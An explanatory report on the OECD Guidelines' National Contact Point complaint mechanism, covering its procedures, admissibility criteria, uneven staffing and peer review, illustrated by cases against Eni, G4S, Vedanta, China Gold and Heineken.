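# OECD National Contact Points: complaints against companies under voluntary standards, and whether frontier AI commitments could have the same

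## How a complaint under the OECD Guidelines works

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the OECD Guidelines) are joint recommendations from governments to companies working across borders. They come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Fifty-two countries have accepted them, including all OECD members and some non-members, such as Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Ukraine. No authority can fine a company for ignoring them. But each of the 52 governments must run an office called a National Contact Point (contact point), where anyone with a legitimate interest can complain that a company has not observed the OECD Guidelines. Such a complaint is officially called a "specific instance".

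The current Guidelines date from June 2023 and have eleven chapters (OECD, 2023). One chapter covers concepts and principles, and another covers general policies. The other nine cover disclosure, human rights, employment and industrial relations, the environment, bribery and other corruption, consumer interests, science and technology, competition, and taxation. Most complaints now draw on the general policies chapter, because it contains the expectation of due diligence. Of the 120 complaints that reached contact points in 2025, 85 cited that chapter, according to the OECD's annual report, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026).

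Due diligence is the continuing process by which a company addresses the harm it is involved in. The OECD divides it into six measures. A company should build responsible conduct into its policies and management; look for actual and possible harms; stop, prevent or reduce them; track the results; report what it has done; and help to remedy harm where appropriate, for instance through payment, restoration or an apology. The effort should match the size of the company and the severity of the harm. Due diligence also covers how customers use a product, including misuse the company could reasonably foresee. It applies to every chapter of the Guidelines except those on competition and taxation.

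For a company, following the OECD Guidelines is "voluntary and not legally enforceable". National law comes first, and where it conflicts with the Guidelines, a company should honour them as far as it can without breaking the law. But governments have bound themselves to set up a contact point, give it staff and money, and open it to periodic review by other countries. They did so through the OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2025), a legal act that dates from 2000 and took its present form in 2023.

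The Decision places only limited obligations on governments. The duty to provide resources takes account of each government's "internal budget capacity and practices". Most of the rules on handling complaints are in Procedures attached to the Decision, where "will" marks an expectation, "should" a recommendation, and "may" guidance. The Procedures create no further obligations under international law. So a government breaks a commitment if it sets up no contact point, but not if its contact point never finds against a company.

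Governments adopted the OECD Guidelines on 21 June 1976 and created the contact points in 1984, at first only to promote the Guidelines. They added the complaint procedure in 2000. A revision in 2011 added a general expectation of due diligence and a human rights chapter, which quickly became the chapter complainants cited most. The 2023 revision expressly extended due diligence to the development, sale, licensing and use of technology, and the OECD followed in 2026 with separate guidance on AI. The 2023 revision also added a recommendation that companies align with international climate goals, strengthened protection for people who raise concerns, and rewrote much of the complaint procedure.

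### Which companies, and which contact point

Governments address the OECD Guidelines to enterprises operating "in or from" their territories. A complaint can therefore go to the contact point of the country where the company has its headquarters or of the country where the problem arose, and only one of the two has to adhere to the Guidelines. A complaint about a Canadian company's mine in Chile could go to either government, since both countries adhere. If the mine were in Zambia, which does not adhere, only the Canadian contact point would be open. If a Chinese company ran the Zambian mine, no contact point would be open, because China does not adhere either.

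The rule extends the procedure well beyond the 52 adhering countries. The OECD reports that contact points have handled complaints about events in more than 110 countries and territories since 2000. Companies headquartered outside the adhering countries, including in China and Singapore, were the subject of 9% of the complaints that closed in 2025, up from none in 2024.

The OECD has deliberately left "multinational enterprise" loosely defined. Ownership can be private, public or mixed, and the recommendations apply to every entity in a group, both parent and subsidiary. Domestic companies should meet the same standards, but OECD Watch, which represents civil society organisations at the OECD, advises potential complainants that complaints can be brought only against companies that work across borders. The loose definition leads to disputes over what counts as a multinational. According to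 FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups that has itself brought complaints, these disputes are a recurring reason contact points reject complaints.

Where two or more adhering countries have a connection to a complaint, their contact points must choose one to lead. By default, this is the contact point in the country where the problem arose. But the headquarters country led in 67% of the 15 complaints closed in 2025 that involved a company from one adhering country and events in another. The OECD attributes this partly to the parties' wishes, which are often for a change in head-office policy rather than a local fix. In 2011, a group of Argentine and Dutch organisations took a complaint about the agricultural company Nidera's conduct in Argentina to the Dutch contact point, arguing that decisions at the Dutch headquarters had produced the local violations. FIDH regards the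 default as a way for parent companies and their governments to shed responsibility, and says the Nidera approach has since become common.

The choice of lead contact point matters because the lead applies its own rules throughout, and rules differ between contact points. If the contact points cannot agree on a lead, the one that received the complaint decides after consulting the others. It can also hand the complaint to another contact point, as Ireland's did when it sent the United States a complaint about Meta and the Rohingya.

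### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

The OECD distinguishes three ways a company can be connected to a harm, and what the company should do depends on which applies. A company that causes a harm should stop it and help to provide remedy. A company contributes to a harm when its conduct leads another party to cause it, makes it easier for them to do so, or gives them an incentive to. The contribution must be substantial, meaning more than minor or trivial. The company should then end its own part, use its influence over the other party to reduce the remaining harm, and help to provide remedy. A company is "directly linked" to a harm when it did nothing to bring the harm about, but a supplier, client, joint venture partner or other business relation caused it in connection with the company's operations, products or services. The company should then use its influence but is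 not expected to provide remedy, although it may choose to take part.

The term "business relationship" includes suppliers several tiers down the chain and businesses that license or use a company's products. Individual consumers generally fall outside it, but a company can still contribute to harm that consumers do. The classification of a company's connection to a harm can change with the circumstances and with how far the company's own precautions reduce the risk.

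A complaint against the British security company G4S shows how a company's duties can depend on whether it caused or contributed to a harm, or was only linked to it through a business relationship. G4S's Israeli business supplied and maintained equipment for military checkpoints and prisons, and the group Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights alleged that this contributed to serious abuses, including the mistreatment of detained children. In May 2014 the UK contact point accepted the complaint but dropped the allegations that G4S had caused or contributed to abuses. G4S declined mediation, but the contact point still examined the remaining issue. According to FIDH, it found in March 2015 that G4S had fallen short of its duty to address harms linked to it through a business relationship, but had not failed to respect human rights in its own operations. As the OECD now explains the scheme, a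 company linked to harm only in this way has a duty to use its influence but no duty to compensate anyone.

### The five steps

The OECD's *FAQ on the NCP Grievance Mechanism* explains that filing a complaint is free and that neither side needs a lawyer. The complainant need not be a victim, so an environmental group with an interest in climate policy can file. The complaint then goes through up to five steps. A complaint from the Niger Delta went through all of them, under the older version of the rules.

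In December 2017 an association of residents of Aggah, in Rivers State, Nigeria, complained about the Italian oil company Eni. Eni had drilled around the town since the 1960s, and the residents alleged that its raised roads and embankments had caused farmland and homes to flood every year for five decades. Nigeria does not adhere to the Guidelines, so they filed with the Italian contact point and, because a Dutch subsidiary was involved, the Dutch one. FIDH, which supported the complaint and is not neutral, has published an account of what followed.

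When more than one country has a stake in a complaint, their contact points coordinate first. Under the current rules, they should agree within two months on which of them will lead. The Italian contact point handled the Eni complaint.

The lead contact point then makes an initial assessment, in which it hears both sides and decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. Accepting a complaint does not imply any view on whether the company did anything wrong. The target for this stage is three months, but the Italian contact point took about seven months to accept the Eni complaint, in July 2018.

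Next the contact point offers its good offices, meaning help in reaching an agreement. Usually this is mediation, by the contact point's own staff or an outside mediator, and either side may refuse. The parties must first agree on terms of reference, and contact points have told the OECD that this is one of the hardest parts. A complainant may publish the complaint and say that the process is under way, but may not reveal facts and arguments that the other side shares during it. In the Eni complaint, an outside conciliator worked with the parties, and in July 2019 they reached a settlement under which the company would urgently build new drainage channels and maintain the existing ones, and a technical expert would check whether the flooding stopped.

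Every complaint ends in a final statement, which the contact point must publish whatever the outcome. If the parties reach an agreement, the statement records it but discloses only the terms that both consent to publish. If they don't, or if the company declines to take part, the OECD expects the statement to name the parties, describe the issues and their positions, explain why the complaint merited examination, and make recommendations where relevant. The contact point may also include a determination, which is a finding on whether the company observed the OECD Guidelines. Both sides can comment on a draft of the statement, but the contact point decides the final text. It cannot order a remedy, so any payment or repair requires the company's agreement. The Aggah residents obtained their promise of drains through such an agreement, which became public three months after it was reached.

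The last step is follow-up, when the contact point asks the parties, usually about a year later, whether the company has kept the agreement or acted on the recommendations. It should publish what it learns. In the Aggah case, Eni had surveyed the ground for a new drainage system by the time FIDH wrote its account, but the Covid-19 pandemic had halted the work, and the residents' representatives were still monitoring it.

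The OECD's indicative timeline for a complaint is 12 months, or 14 where contact points have to coordinate. This covers the initial assessment, roughly six months for good offices and roughly three for the final statement. Complaints concluded in 2025 took about 29 months on average.

### The six criteria, and a complaint that failed two of them

The initial assessment is where many complaints end, so its criteria deserve a closer look. The OECD lists six matters that a contact point takes into account:

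- who the complainant is, and what interest they have in the matter;
- whether the issue is "material", meaning relevant to the OECD Guidelines, and "substantiated", meaning that sufficient and credible information supports it;
- whether the OECD Guidelines cover the company;
- whether there seems to be a link between the company's activities and the issue;
- how far the applicable law, or parallel proceedings elsewhere, limit what the contact point can contribute;
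- whether examining the issue would serve the purposes and effectiveness of the OECD Guidelines.

A National Contact Point weighs these considerations together, and a complaint can do well on most of them and still fail, as one did in Australia. In the Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (26 June 2026), an independent examiner, John Southalan, worked through the list in order.

The complainant, a man in the Philippines, said he had been the country head of a delivery centre in Manila. His employer, a Philippine business related to an Australian labour-hire company, supplied technology and support staff to an Australian health and retail group. He started in January 2025 and lost his job that July. He said this was retaliation for reporting that the Manila entity could not lawfully employ local staff under its licence as a "regional headquarters". The labour-hire company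 said he had not met its performance standards during a 180-day probation. On 28 October 2025 he complained about the labour-hire company, the business that used his services, and that business's parent. Southalan kept all the parties anonymous.

The OECD Guidelines plainly covered the companies, so the complaint met the third criterion. It met the first, second and fourth only on the issues that concerned the man himself: his dismissal, the companies' handling of his reports and the use of his personal data. He had an obvious interest in these issues and had supplied enough material to make them plausible. He gave no support for his wider allegations about conditions for some 1,900 other staff. Whether the Manila entity could lawfully employ people was a question for Philippine authorities. The companies that used his services argued that the labour-hire structure distanced them from his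 employment. Southalan did not accept this, since expectations under the OECD Guidelines extend to business relationships, and he had seen filings indicating that staff of one of these companies had asked for the man's removal from its account.

The complaint failed on the fifth criterion, which concerns parallel proceedings. The man had taken the same events to at least 14 other agencies, commissions and tribunals in the two countries, including Australia's Fair Work Commission, which was already dealing with who had employed him and why he was dismissed. Parallel proceedings do not rule out a complaint if good offices could still make a positive contribution without seriously prejudicing the other case. Southalan thought the contribution would be minimal and the risk of prejudice real. The complaint also failed the sixth criterion, largely for the same reasons. It was essentially a dispute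 about domestic employment and company law, and it had changed repeatedly. He cited recent decisions by the Norwegian contact point rejecting similar disputes between one employee and one employer. Contact points read each other's decisions but are not bound by them.

The reasoning on the fifth criterion is hard to fault, but the sixth is more open to argument. It is broad enough that a contact point could use it against almost any complaint it would prefer not to handle, and here it mostly repeated the fifth. The Australian National Contact Point stated plainly that the rejection was not a finding that the companies had behaved well. The decision took eight months, partly because the contact point had to establish which provisions the complainant meant. At one stage he cited five paragraphs of a taxation chapter that has only two. Southalan noted signs that the complainant had used generative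 AI to write some submissions without always checking them, but made no finding on this and did not question the complainant's good faith. The problem appears not to be confined to Australia, since contact points have told the OECD that they want training in dealing with AI-generated complaints.

The word "substantiated" causes more trouble than any other on the list. The Australian procedures require only a plausible link between the company and the issue, so one of the companies objected when the word was applied to allegations it disputed. Other contact points have demanded far more evidence. For the period before the 2023 revision, FIDH counted 43 rejections for insufficient evidence among 250 complaints from communities, individuals and non-governmental organisations, or 17%. One was a 2017 complaint by FIDH and two other groups that the Italian telecoms company Italtel risked helping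 Iran to censor the internet by signing a memorandum of understanding with the state-linked operator. The Italian contact point rejected it in May 2018, partly because the memorandum had not yet become a contract. FIDH's objection seems right in principle, because due diligence is about finding possible harms before they happen, and a contact point that waits for the contract has given up that part of the job. The 2023 text defines "substantiated", which the older one did not, but "sufficient and credible" still leaves each contact point to decide how much evidence is enough.

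### Fifty-two offices, unevenly built

Governments may organise their contact points as they like, and the structures vary. In 2025, the OECD counted 20 contact points inside a single ministry or agency, some with only one official. Another 11 brought together several ministries. In 14, representatives of business, trade unions or civil society sat alongside officials, and four consisted of government-appointed outside experts. The remaining three mixed these models. Many contact points also have an advisory body, so 85% give outside groups some role. Business is represented in 43 contact points and civil society organisations in 33.

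Resources vary even more. The network had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff in 2025, fewer than two per country on average. The best-staffed contact point had the equivalent of seven, and the worst-staffed had a tenth of one. More than a third operated with one full-time post or less, and a quarter of all staff were new to the job that year. An office with a tenth of a full-time post seems unlikely to be able to run a mediation between an oil company and a village on another continent, however good its written procedures are.

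Contact points also differ in their willingness to make determinations. The 2023 revision added this option to the Procedures, though some contact points, such as the British one in the G4S complaint, already made them. A contact point may make a determination at its own discretion, if national law and its own procedures allow. Only seven of the 52 did so in complaints that closed between 2023 and 2025. Practice also differs when a company refuses to take part. Some contact points examine the merits without the company, while others, FIDH reports, reject the complaint, which in effect gives the company a veto. A few governments attach consequences to refusal. In 2025, 17% of contact points passed information about companies' involvement in complaints to the officials who decide on export credits, trade promotion and similar support.

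### Functional equivalence and peer review

The OECD's answer to this unevenness is "functional equivalence", meaning that contact points may look different but should all work equally well. The OECD's *Action Plan to Strengthen National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct 2025-2027* (2025) describes it as an "effectiveness floor" of seven criteria: a contact point should be visible, accessible, transparent, accountable, impartial and equitable, predictable, and compatible with the OECD Guidelines. Some of these are concrete. For example, accessibility rules out a filing fee, and predictability calls for published procedures with time frames.

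The minimum quality of contact points matters because complainants who have a choice will go to the better ones, which then take on the others' share of cases, while people who have no choice may get no real hearing. Five contact points received 52% of all new complaints in 2025. Three of the 52 contact points still had no complaint procedures of their own that year, 25 years after the mechanism began. The OECD warns that the gap between the contact points on track to meet the criteria and those that struggle may widen.

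The OECD's Investment Committee, on which the governments sit, supervises contact points in two ways, neither of which works as an appeal. It can clarify what the OECD Guidelines mean, and it can consider a submission that a contact point has mishandled a complaint. Only a government, OECD Watch or the official business and trade union bodies at the OECD may make such a submission, so an individual complainant needs one of them to sponsor it. The Committee responds by consensus, which the government under criticism is normally expected to join, and it may not reach conclusions about any company's conduct.

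The other kind, peer review, was voluntary from 2009 to 2024. In 2017 ministers aimed to have every country reviewed by 2023, and the 2023 revision made reviews compulsory. Under the OECD's *Modalities for Peer Reviews of National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2025), each contact point is reviewed about every seven years. Representatives of two other contact points carry out the review with support from OECD staff. They spend six months gathering questionnaires from the contact point, other contact points and outside groups, then visit, discuss past complaints and write a report with recommendations. Business, trade union and civil society bodies can propose people for the team to hear, and a respondent with a complaint pending can ask for anonymity. To prevent an exchange of favours, a contact point may not review one that served on its own review team. The first eight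 compulsory reviews, including those of the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Italy, began in 2025.

How much the contact points will change is uncertain. *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, a journal article on the revision, finds that the new procedures suggest progressive measures to governments but largely do not require specific improvements. The voluntary reviews still give some reason for hope. In 2025, eight contact points reported on 68 recommendations from the year before, of which they had carried out 36 in full and 25 in part. Recommendations that called for a different structure or more money were among those that proved hard to carry out.

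## Vedanta and China Gold: mining companies that refused to take part

Vedanta Resources and China Gold, two mining companies, both declined mediation and ignored the recommendations that followed. The UK contact point's finding against Vedanta probably had little to do with the Indian government's decision, 11 months later, to reject the company's planned mine in India. Less changed at China Gold's mine in Tibet, but the complaint led Canada to penalize the company for refusing to take part.

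### The complaint about the Niyamgiri hills

Vedanta was a British-registered company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange. It planned an open-pit mine in the Niyamgiri hills of Orissa (now Odisha) to supply bauxite, the ore of aluminium, to a refinery it had already built nearby. It pursued the project through an Indian subsidiary and a joint venture with a mining company owned by the state government. The Dongria Kondh, an indigenous people, live in the hills and hold them sacred.

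On 19 December 2008 Survival International, a London-based organisation that campaigns for tribal peoples, complained to the UK contact point, alleging that Vedanta had never consulted the Dongria Kondh about the mine or studied how it would affect them. Survival argued that the company had therefore disregarded India's human rights commitments and broken the Forest Rights Act, a 2006 Indian law on the rights of people who live in forests. Vedanta denied all of this in two letters. It questioned whether Survival had the community's backing, pointed to public hearings in 2002 and 2003, and argued that the Supreme Court of India had already approved the project.

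The contact point accepted the complaint on 27 March 2009. Vedanta declined mediation ten days later, so the contact point examined the allegations itself and asked both sides for evidence. Survival sent a great deal of evidence. Vedanta asked for more time and then sent its 2008 sustainability report.

The contact point checked the company's claims one by one, although it could have upheld the complaint more or less by default, as the text in the OECD's *Report by the Chair of the 2010 Annual Meeting* (2010) shows. Since most of the material came from the complainant, it gave more weight to the independent sources within it, such as the Indian census, an academic study of the tribe and the findings of a committee that advised the Supreme Court on forests. It found that the June 2002 hearing concerned only the refinery. A hearing in February 2003 did cover the mine, but only ten people, including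 the chair, signed the attendance sheet, and six spoke. About 30 signed at another hearing that March. As far as the contact point could establish, the only notice of these meetings was in English in local newspapers, in an area where the company's own study put literacy at 19.7%. It found no evidence that any Dongria Kondh had known about them. It also read the two Supreme Court orders that Vedanta relied on and concluded that neither dealt with consultation.

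In its final statement of 25 September 2009, the contact point determined that Vedanta had failed to observe three provisions of the OECD Guidelines as they then stood. The company had not consulted the community adequately or in good time, had no effective practices for building trust with it, and had not respected its human rights consistently with India's commitments. The contact point made no finding on the Forest Rights Act, because Survival had not shown that the Act obliged companies to consult anyone, and because ruling on a breach of Indian law for its own sake was outside the contact point's remit.

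The contact point recommended that Vedanta consult the Dongria Kondh immediately, in a language and form they could easily understand, and respect the outcome. It also recommended that the company assess the effects on human and indigenous rights before finalising any project. Both sides were to report back by 29 December. Vedanta said publicly that it completely disagreed with the findings, according to domain-b's *UK agency slams Vedanta's Orissa bauxite mine* (2009).

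The contact point published its follow-up statement on 12 March 2010. Survival had sent a team to three Dongria Kondh villages the previous December, and residents said nobody from the company had come to explain the mine or ask what they thought. Survival also alleged that people paid by Vedanta had obstructed the visit. Vedanta denied paying anyone. It said it was already engaging with the tribe through a state-sponsored development agency and that its consultation met the recommendations. The contact point summarised both accounts without examining either, encouraged the two sides to talk, and ended the procedure.

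This seems a worse failing than the lack of a penalty. The contact point had spent months finding out what happened at poorly attended meetings six years earlier, but then did not try to find out whether anyone had visited the villages since September. The OECD's online record, *Environmental impacts of a planned bauxite mine in India*, accurately lists the complaint as "concluded", and OECD Watch's database is also accurate in listing it as "no resolution".

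### Who stopped the mine

Opposition to the mine within the Indian state began before the complaint. The Supreme Court's forest committee advised against the mine in 2005. The environment ministry nevertheless approved it in principle on 11 December 2008, eight days before Survival complained, and the state of Orissa applied for final clearance in August 2009. According to the Indian Ministry of Environment and Forests' *Decision on Grant of Forest Clearance in Kalahandi and Rayagada Districts* (2010), the ministry's Forest Advisory Committee recommended in November 2009 holding back clearance until the authorities had settled the community's claims under the Forest Rights Act, and three experts then visited the site. On 12 March 2010 the ministry released their findings, which documented violations of tribal people's rights and of forest law, according to Amnesty International's *India*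 (2010). By coincidence, the UK contact point published its follow-up the same day, without having examined anything.

A second committee, under the former civil servant Naresh Saxena, reported that August. It found that the mine would strip more than seven square kilometres of hilltop on which 28 villages depended. About 1,450 Dongria Kondh, a fifth of the tribe, lived in those villages. The committee also found that the Orissa government had forwarded false certificates and that Vedanta's refinery had illegally enclosed 26 hectares of village forest. The Forest Advisory Committee concluded from the report that nobody had consulted the tribes when seeking clearance for the project, as the UK contact point had found a year earlier. On 24 August 2010 the ministry refused clearance.

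Orissa's mining company challenged the refusal in the Supreme Court, which ruled on 18 April 2013. The judgment, available from Indian Kanoon, deals mainly with the rights of forest peoples under the Forest Rights Act. Amnesty International reported at the time that the court left the question to the village assemblies, which had three months to decide independently and inform the ministry. Twelve assemblies voted that year, and according to *Mining Cases in India, with a Special Focus on Vedanta* (2017) all of them rejected the mine.

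The contact point can probably take little credit for this. The ministry's chronology of the project, which runs from 2005 to August 2010, leaves out the British finding. The Supreme Court's survey of international norms covers labour conventions, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the UN declaration on indigenous peoples, but not the OECD Guidelines. More tellingly, the refusal rested largely on the Forest Rights Act, the one part of the complaint that the contact point had declined to examine. On 3 August 2009, seven weeks before the determination, the ministry had issued a circular requiring the consent of the communities concerned. Even Survival, in the press release on its victory reproduced in Mines and Communities' *UK government finds Vedanta in major breach of trust* (2009), noted that India's environment minister had admitted in August that the project should never have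 been approved.

The investors who sold their shares are a more plausible route for the contact point's influence, though the dates are awkward here too:

- Norway's government pension fund had sold its holding, worth about 70 million kroner, by the end of October 2007, more than a year before the complaint. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Metals and mining company excluded from the investment universe* (2007) cites the fund's own ethics council, which had commissioned its own studies of the company.
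- The Church of England (2010) announced on 5 February 2010 that it had sold shares worth about £3.8 million. Its advisers had taken up the matter in June 2009, after the contact point accepted the complaint but before the determination, and one of them had visited the site. The announcement does not mention the contact point. OECD Watch's *Church of England disinvests from Vedanta Resources* (2010) goes no further than pointing out that the complaint had raised the same issues.
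- The Dutch pension manager PGGM sold a stake of €13 million in July 2010, after two years of talks with the company. Those talks must have begun before the complaint or at about the same time.

In an interview for Open's *Another Global Investor Drops Vedanta*, Survival named other investors that had sold their Vedanta shares, including Martin Currie Investments and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Survival was an interested party because it had campaigned for the sales.

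The complaint may still have had some influence. *Dutch manager PGGM drops India's Vedanta over ethical concerns* (Investment & Pensions Europe, 2010) reports PGGM's view that Vedanta's refusal to cooperate had put its reputation increasingly at risk, and that this had become a financial risk. A finding from the company's own home government can only have added to that risk. It also gave Survival stronger evidence than its own word to show to shareholders and journalists. But the sums divested were small for a FTSE 100 company, and selling shares did not stop the mine. India's ministry stopped it, under pressure from a campaign that used the complaint as one tool among several, and the villages then rejected the mine themselves. The contact point's determination was correct and came almost a year before the ministry's refusal, but it is hard to identify a decision that would have gone the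 other way without it.

### China Gold and the price of staying away

In the Canadian case, the company said even less. China Gold International Resources has its headquarters in British Columbia and its shares trade in Toronto, but it is the overseas arm of China National Gold, a state-owned company and China's largest gold producer. It owns a copper and gold mine in the Gyama valley in Tibet. On 29 March 2013 a landslide there buried a workers' camp and killed 83 people.

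The Canada Tibet Committee, a Montreal organisation, complained on 28 January 2014 on behalf of local people, whom it did not name in order to protect them. China does not adhere to the OECD Guidelines, so the complaint was possible only because the company was registered in Canada. The committee alleged that mining had caused the landslide and that the company had ignored earlier warnings. It also alleged forced evictions, discriminatory hiring, harm to local water, and a refusal to let independent inspectors investigate the disaster.

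China Gold replied in April that it would not engage or provide information. The contact point accepted part of the complaint in August. Some of the issues, including resettlement and freedom of association, appeared to be Chinese government policy and so outside the contact point's mandate, although it thought the two sides could still discuss them. It offered to arrange a dialogue and gave both sides until 28 November 2014 to answer.

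Two weeks before that deadline, on 14 November, the Canadian government published a new strategy for mining, oil and gas companies working abroad. Taking part in the contact point's procedure remained voluntary, but a company that refused would now face the withdrawal of government support in foreign markets. That support consisted of help from the Trade Commissioner Service, letters of support, lobbying of foreign governments on the company's behalf and places on trade missions. Export Development Canada, the state-owned export lender, would also consider a refusal when deciding on finance. The contact point wrote to China Gold to explain this in November and again in February 2015, when it repeated its offer. The company did not reply to either letter.

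The Canadian National Contact Point's *Final Statement on the Request for Review* (2015), dated 8 April, applied the new policy in milder words than the strategy had used. It said that the company's absence would "be taken into consideration" if it applied for enhanced trade support or export finance. To regain access, China Gold would have to bring a request to the contact point itself or show that it had held good-faith talks with the complainant. The Canada Tibet Committee understood this as a withdrawal of support, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described it the same way in its headline, *China Gold subject to withdrawal of Canadian Govt. trade support*. However, the statement affected only future applications and did not cancel any support China Gold was already receiving.

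The Canadian statement was much weaker on the merits than the British one. The contact point concluded only that China Gold "has not demonstrated" that its operations were consistent with the OECD Guidelines. This finding concerns the company's failure to respond and leaves open whether mining caused the landslide. The contact point recommended dialogue, audits of the company's environmental, labour and human rights record, and publication of the results.

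The penalty is unusual in that it applies to a company that stays away, so a contact point can trigger it without first proving misconduct. This is useful for the many contact points that make no determinations. But a company could presumably attend the mediation, concede nothing and keep its support. The penalty therefore seems a reasonable way to get companies to attend, which is often the hardest part, though it does much less to secure a remedy once they do.

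China Gold is also a poor test of whether the threat works, since the company had refused to engage seven months before the policy existed. The case shows only that the threat did not change the company's mind. In *Disciplining Chinese SOEs and their Global Operations* (2015), the law professor Larry Catá Backer called the Canadian statement a "tentative effort" to hold Chinese state-owned enterprises to these standards, which seems about right.

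### If the company does not care

A contact point's finding works by giving other people an official reason to act. Investors can sell, lenders can refuse or set conditions, export agencies can withhold help, and regulators or courts can use the evidence. In the Vedanta complaint, the UK contact point did not arrange for any of this to happen. Canada arranged one such consequence in advance, so that at least one third party would be sure to read the statement.

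The obvious objection is that a company loses nothing by refusing to take part if it needs nothing from trade officials or investors. China Gold nearly fits this description. The Chinese state owns its parent company and its mine is in China, so it is hard to see how a Canadian trade commissioner could have helped it there. Vedanta was less insulated, but Survival described its founder, Anil Agarwal, as the majority owner, and a church or pension fund could not have threatened his control by selling its shares.

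One reply is that few companies are as indifferent as they look. Both of these had listed on foreign stock exchanges, presumably because they wanted outside investment, and a published finding remains available to any lender or partner who later checks. Refusing to take part also puts a company at a disadvantage when the contact point goes ahead anyway. Vedanta submitted little evidence, so the determination relied mostly on its opponent's.

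A better reply is that a company can ignore a contact point's finding and still depend on someone who agrees with it. Vedanta rejected the finding but still lost the mine, because it needed forest clearance and the Indian government refused to grant it. This reply concedes most of the objection, though, because the power to block the mine belonged to India, which used it for its own reasons. In Tibet, the state that controlled the land also owned China Gold's parent company, so there was no independent government that might have acted on a finding.

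## Heineken in Congo: a settlement that paid former workers

Unlike Vedanta and China Gold, the Dutch brewer Heineken agreed to negotiate. A group of 168 former workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo had complained about how they lost their jobs during a war. Heineken reached a confidential settlement with them in August 2017, 20 months after the complaint, and it included money. Such payments are rare. The Australian bank ANZ also paid, in a complaint about families evicted for a Cambodian sugar plantation, but only after more than five years, a failed mediation, a critical statement and a public campaign.

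### The dismissals in Bukavu

Bralima makes beer and soft drinks in Congo, and Heineken has indirectly owned about 95% of it since 1987. The dispute concerned workers who left Bralima's brewery in Bukavu, in eastern Congo, between 1999 and 2003. A rebel movement, RCD-Goma, effectively controlled the region at the time.

The Dutch National Contact Point's *Final Statement Former employees of Bralima vs. Bralima and Heineken* (2017) records the workers' allegations. Some said that Bralima had forced them into early retirement in 2000 without notice or reasons, which drastically cut their state pensions. Others said that managers had called them in at short notice and shown them an "amicable" separation agreement that the company had already signed. They would get nothing unless they countersigned immediately. Bralima also carried out mass dismissals in 2000, which needed official approval.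 According to the complaint, it got that approval from RCD-Goma and then replaced the workers with temporary staff. The workers wanted €200 million for themselves and their families, or about €1.2 million per worker.

Bralima and Heineken replied that the war had sharply reduced revenue and threatened the brewery's survival. They said that everyone who left had received at least the legal minimum, that any calculation errors were not deliberate, and that they had found no sign of cooperation with the rebels.

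It is unclear why Congolese courts had not settled the matter. The contact point's statement mentions no court case, and neither does SOMO's *Historic agreement between Heineken and former Congolese workers seeking remedy*, an account by a Dutch organisation that advised the workers. The war probably partly explains this, because anyone challenging a dismissal that the rebels had approved would have had to do so in rebel-held territory. But the war does not explain the 12 years between 2003 and the complaint. John Namegabe Bugabo, one of the workers' three representatives, said only that they had sought remedy "for many years".

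Congo does not adhere to the OECD Guidelines, so the workers turned to the contact point in Heineken's home country. Bugabo and two other former employees filed the complaint on 14 December 2015, with a mandate signed by 148 of the workers. SOMO and Afrewatch, a Congolese organisation, advised them.

The complaint could have failed because the dispute was so old. Some contact points set time limits, in some cases of just one year, according to OECD Watch's *Six secrets to success*, an analysis of the Heineken complaint. The Dutch contact point has no limit. It applied the 2000 version of the OECD Guidelines, which had no provision on corporate groups, so it treated Bralima as a very close business partner of Heineken.

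### Mediation in Bukavu, Kampala and Paris

The contact point spoke to the workers' representatives by phone in January 2016 and met Heineken in February. Heineken proposed that the workers first talk to Bralima's managers without the contact point, and the two sides met in Bukavu in April. Both reported that the meeting had produced nothing new.

The contact point accepted the complaint in its initial assessment of 28 June 2016. It said it would not investigate individual dismissals and could not award compensation, but could help the two sides reach an agreement. Heineken, the contact point and former workers later discussed the case at a UN forum in Geneva, where it emerged that the contact point had come under early pressure to reject the complaint. OECD Watch attributes the contact point's resistance to its structure, in which four independent members make the decisions and government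 officials only advise.

Both sides asked for an outside mediator, and the contact point appointed one who knew the region. In December 2016 the mediator visited the brewery in Bukavu and met Bralima officials and more than 60 former employees. Formal talks followed in January 2017 at the Dutch embassy in Kampala, Uganda, because the parties wanted neutral ground outside Congo. There they agreed on next steps, but not yet on money.

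Heineken and Bralima proposed an expert in Congolese labour law, whom the contact point and the workers' representatives approved. In March the expert and Heineken met about 150 former employees in Bukavu, and between April and June the expert reviewed the surviving records. The two sides met again on 30 June at the Dutch embassy in Paris. In July Heineken returned to Bukavu to meet about 140 of the workers. On 18 August the contact point announced that the parties had resolved the complaint.

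The Dutch government covered part of the cost. The contact point helped pay for three of the workers to travel to Kampala and translated key documents between French and English, and the embassies hosted the talks. OECD Watch says the mediation could not have happened without the travel money.

Because the terms are secret, what each side conceded can only be inferred from public information. Heineken gave up most of its opening position. Kwant's *Is HEINEKEN truly “Brewing a Better World”?* quotes the company's 2016 argument that Bralima had followed procedures carefully, that the matter was Bralima's to handle, and that the complaint procedure was "forward looking". A year later Heineken was negotiating over dismissals from the turn of the century. The workers settled for a small fraction of what they had asked for, agreed to keep the terms secret, and got no finding on whether their allegations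 were true.

Heineken had reasons to stay in mediation. The Dutch contact point tells companies at the start that if they refuse to engage, or if mediation fails, it will investigate and publish a determination. A company that it finds in breach can lose Dutch export credit guarantees and other state support. Heineken's representative in Geneva said that newspaper coverage had also helped persuade management to engage.

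### How much Heineken paid

Neither the company nor the contact point has published a figure, and the ones in circulation differ:

- The Dutch newspaper NRC reported €1.1 million on the day of the final statement, according to OECD Watch.
- Erkens (2018), in *After Fourteen Years the OECD NCP of The Netherlands Serves Justice*, cites media reports of $1.3 million, which is probably the same sum in dollars. Erkens, a professor of labour law at Leiden, notes that Heineken had not confirmed paying anything.
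- OECD Watch gives about $2 million, with up to $45,000 for some individual workers and widows, and says that the figure came out at the Geneva forum.

The Dutch government has since confirmed a payment but not its size. Its action plan on business and human rights, which Global NAPs' *NL* quotes, refers to an agreement on "financial compensation by Heineken to the 168 former employees". If split evenly, the lowest figure is about €6,500 each and the highest is about $12,000. In either case, the workers got around 1% or less of their original demand.

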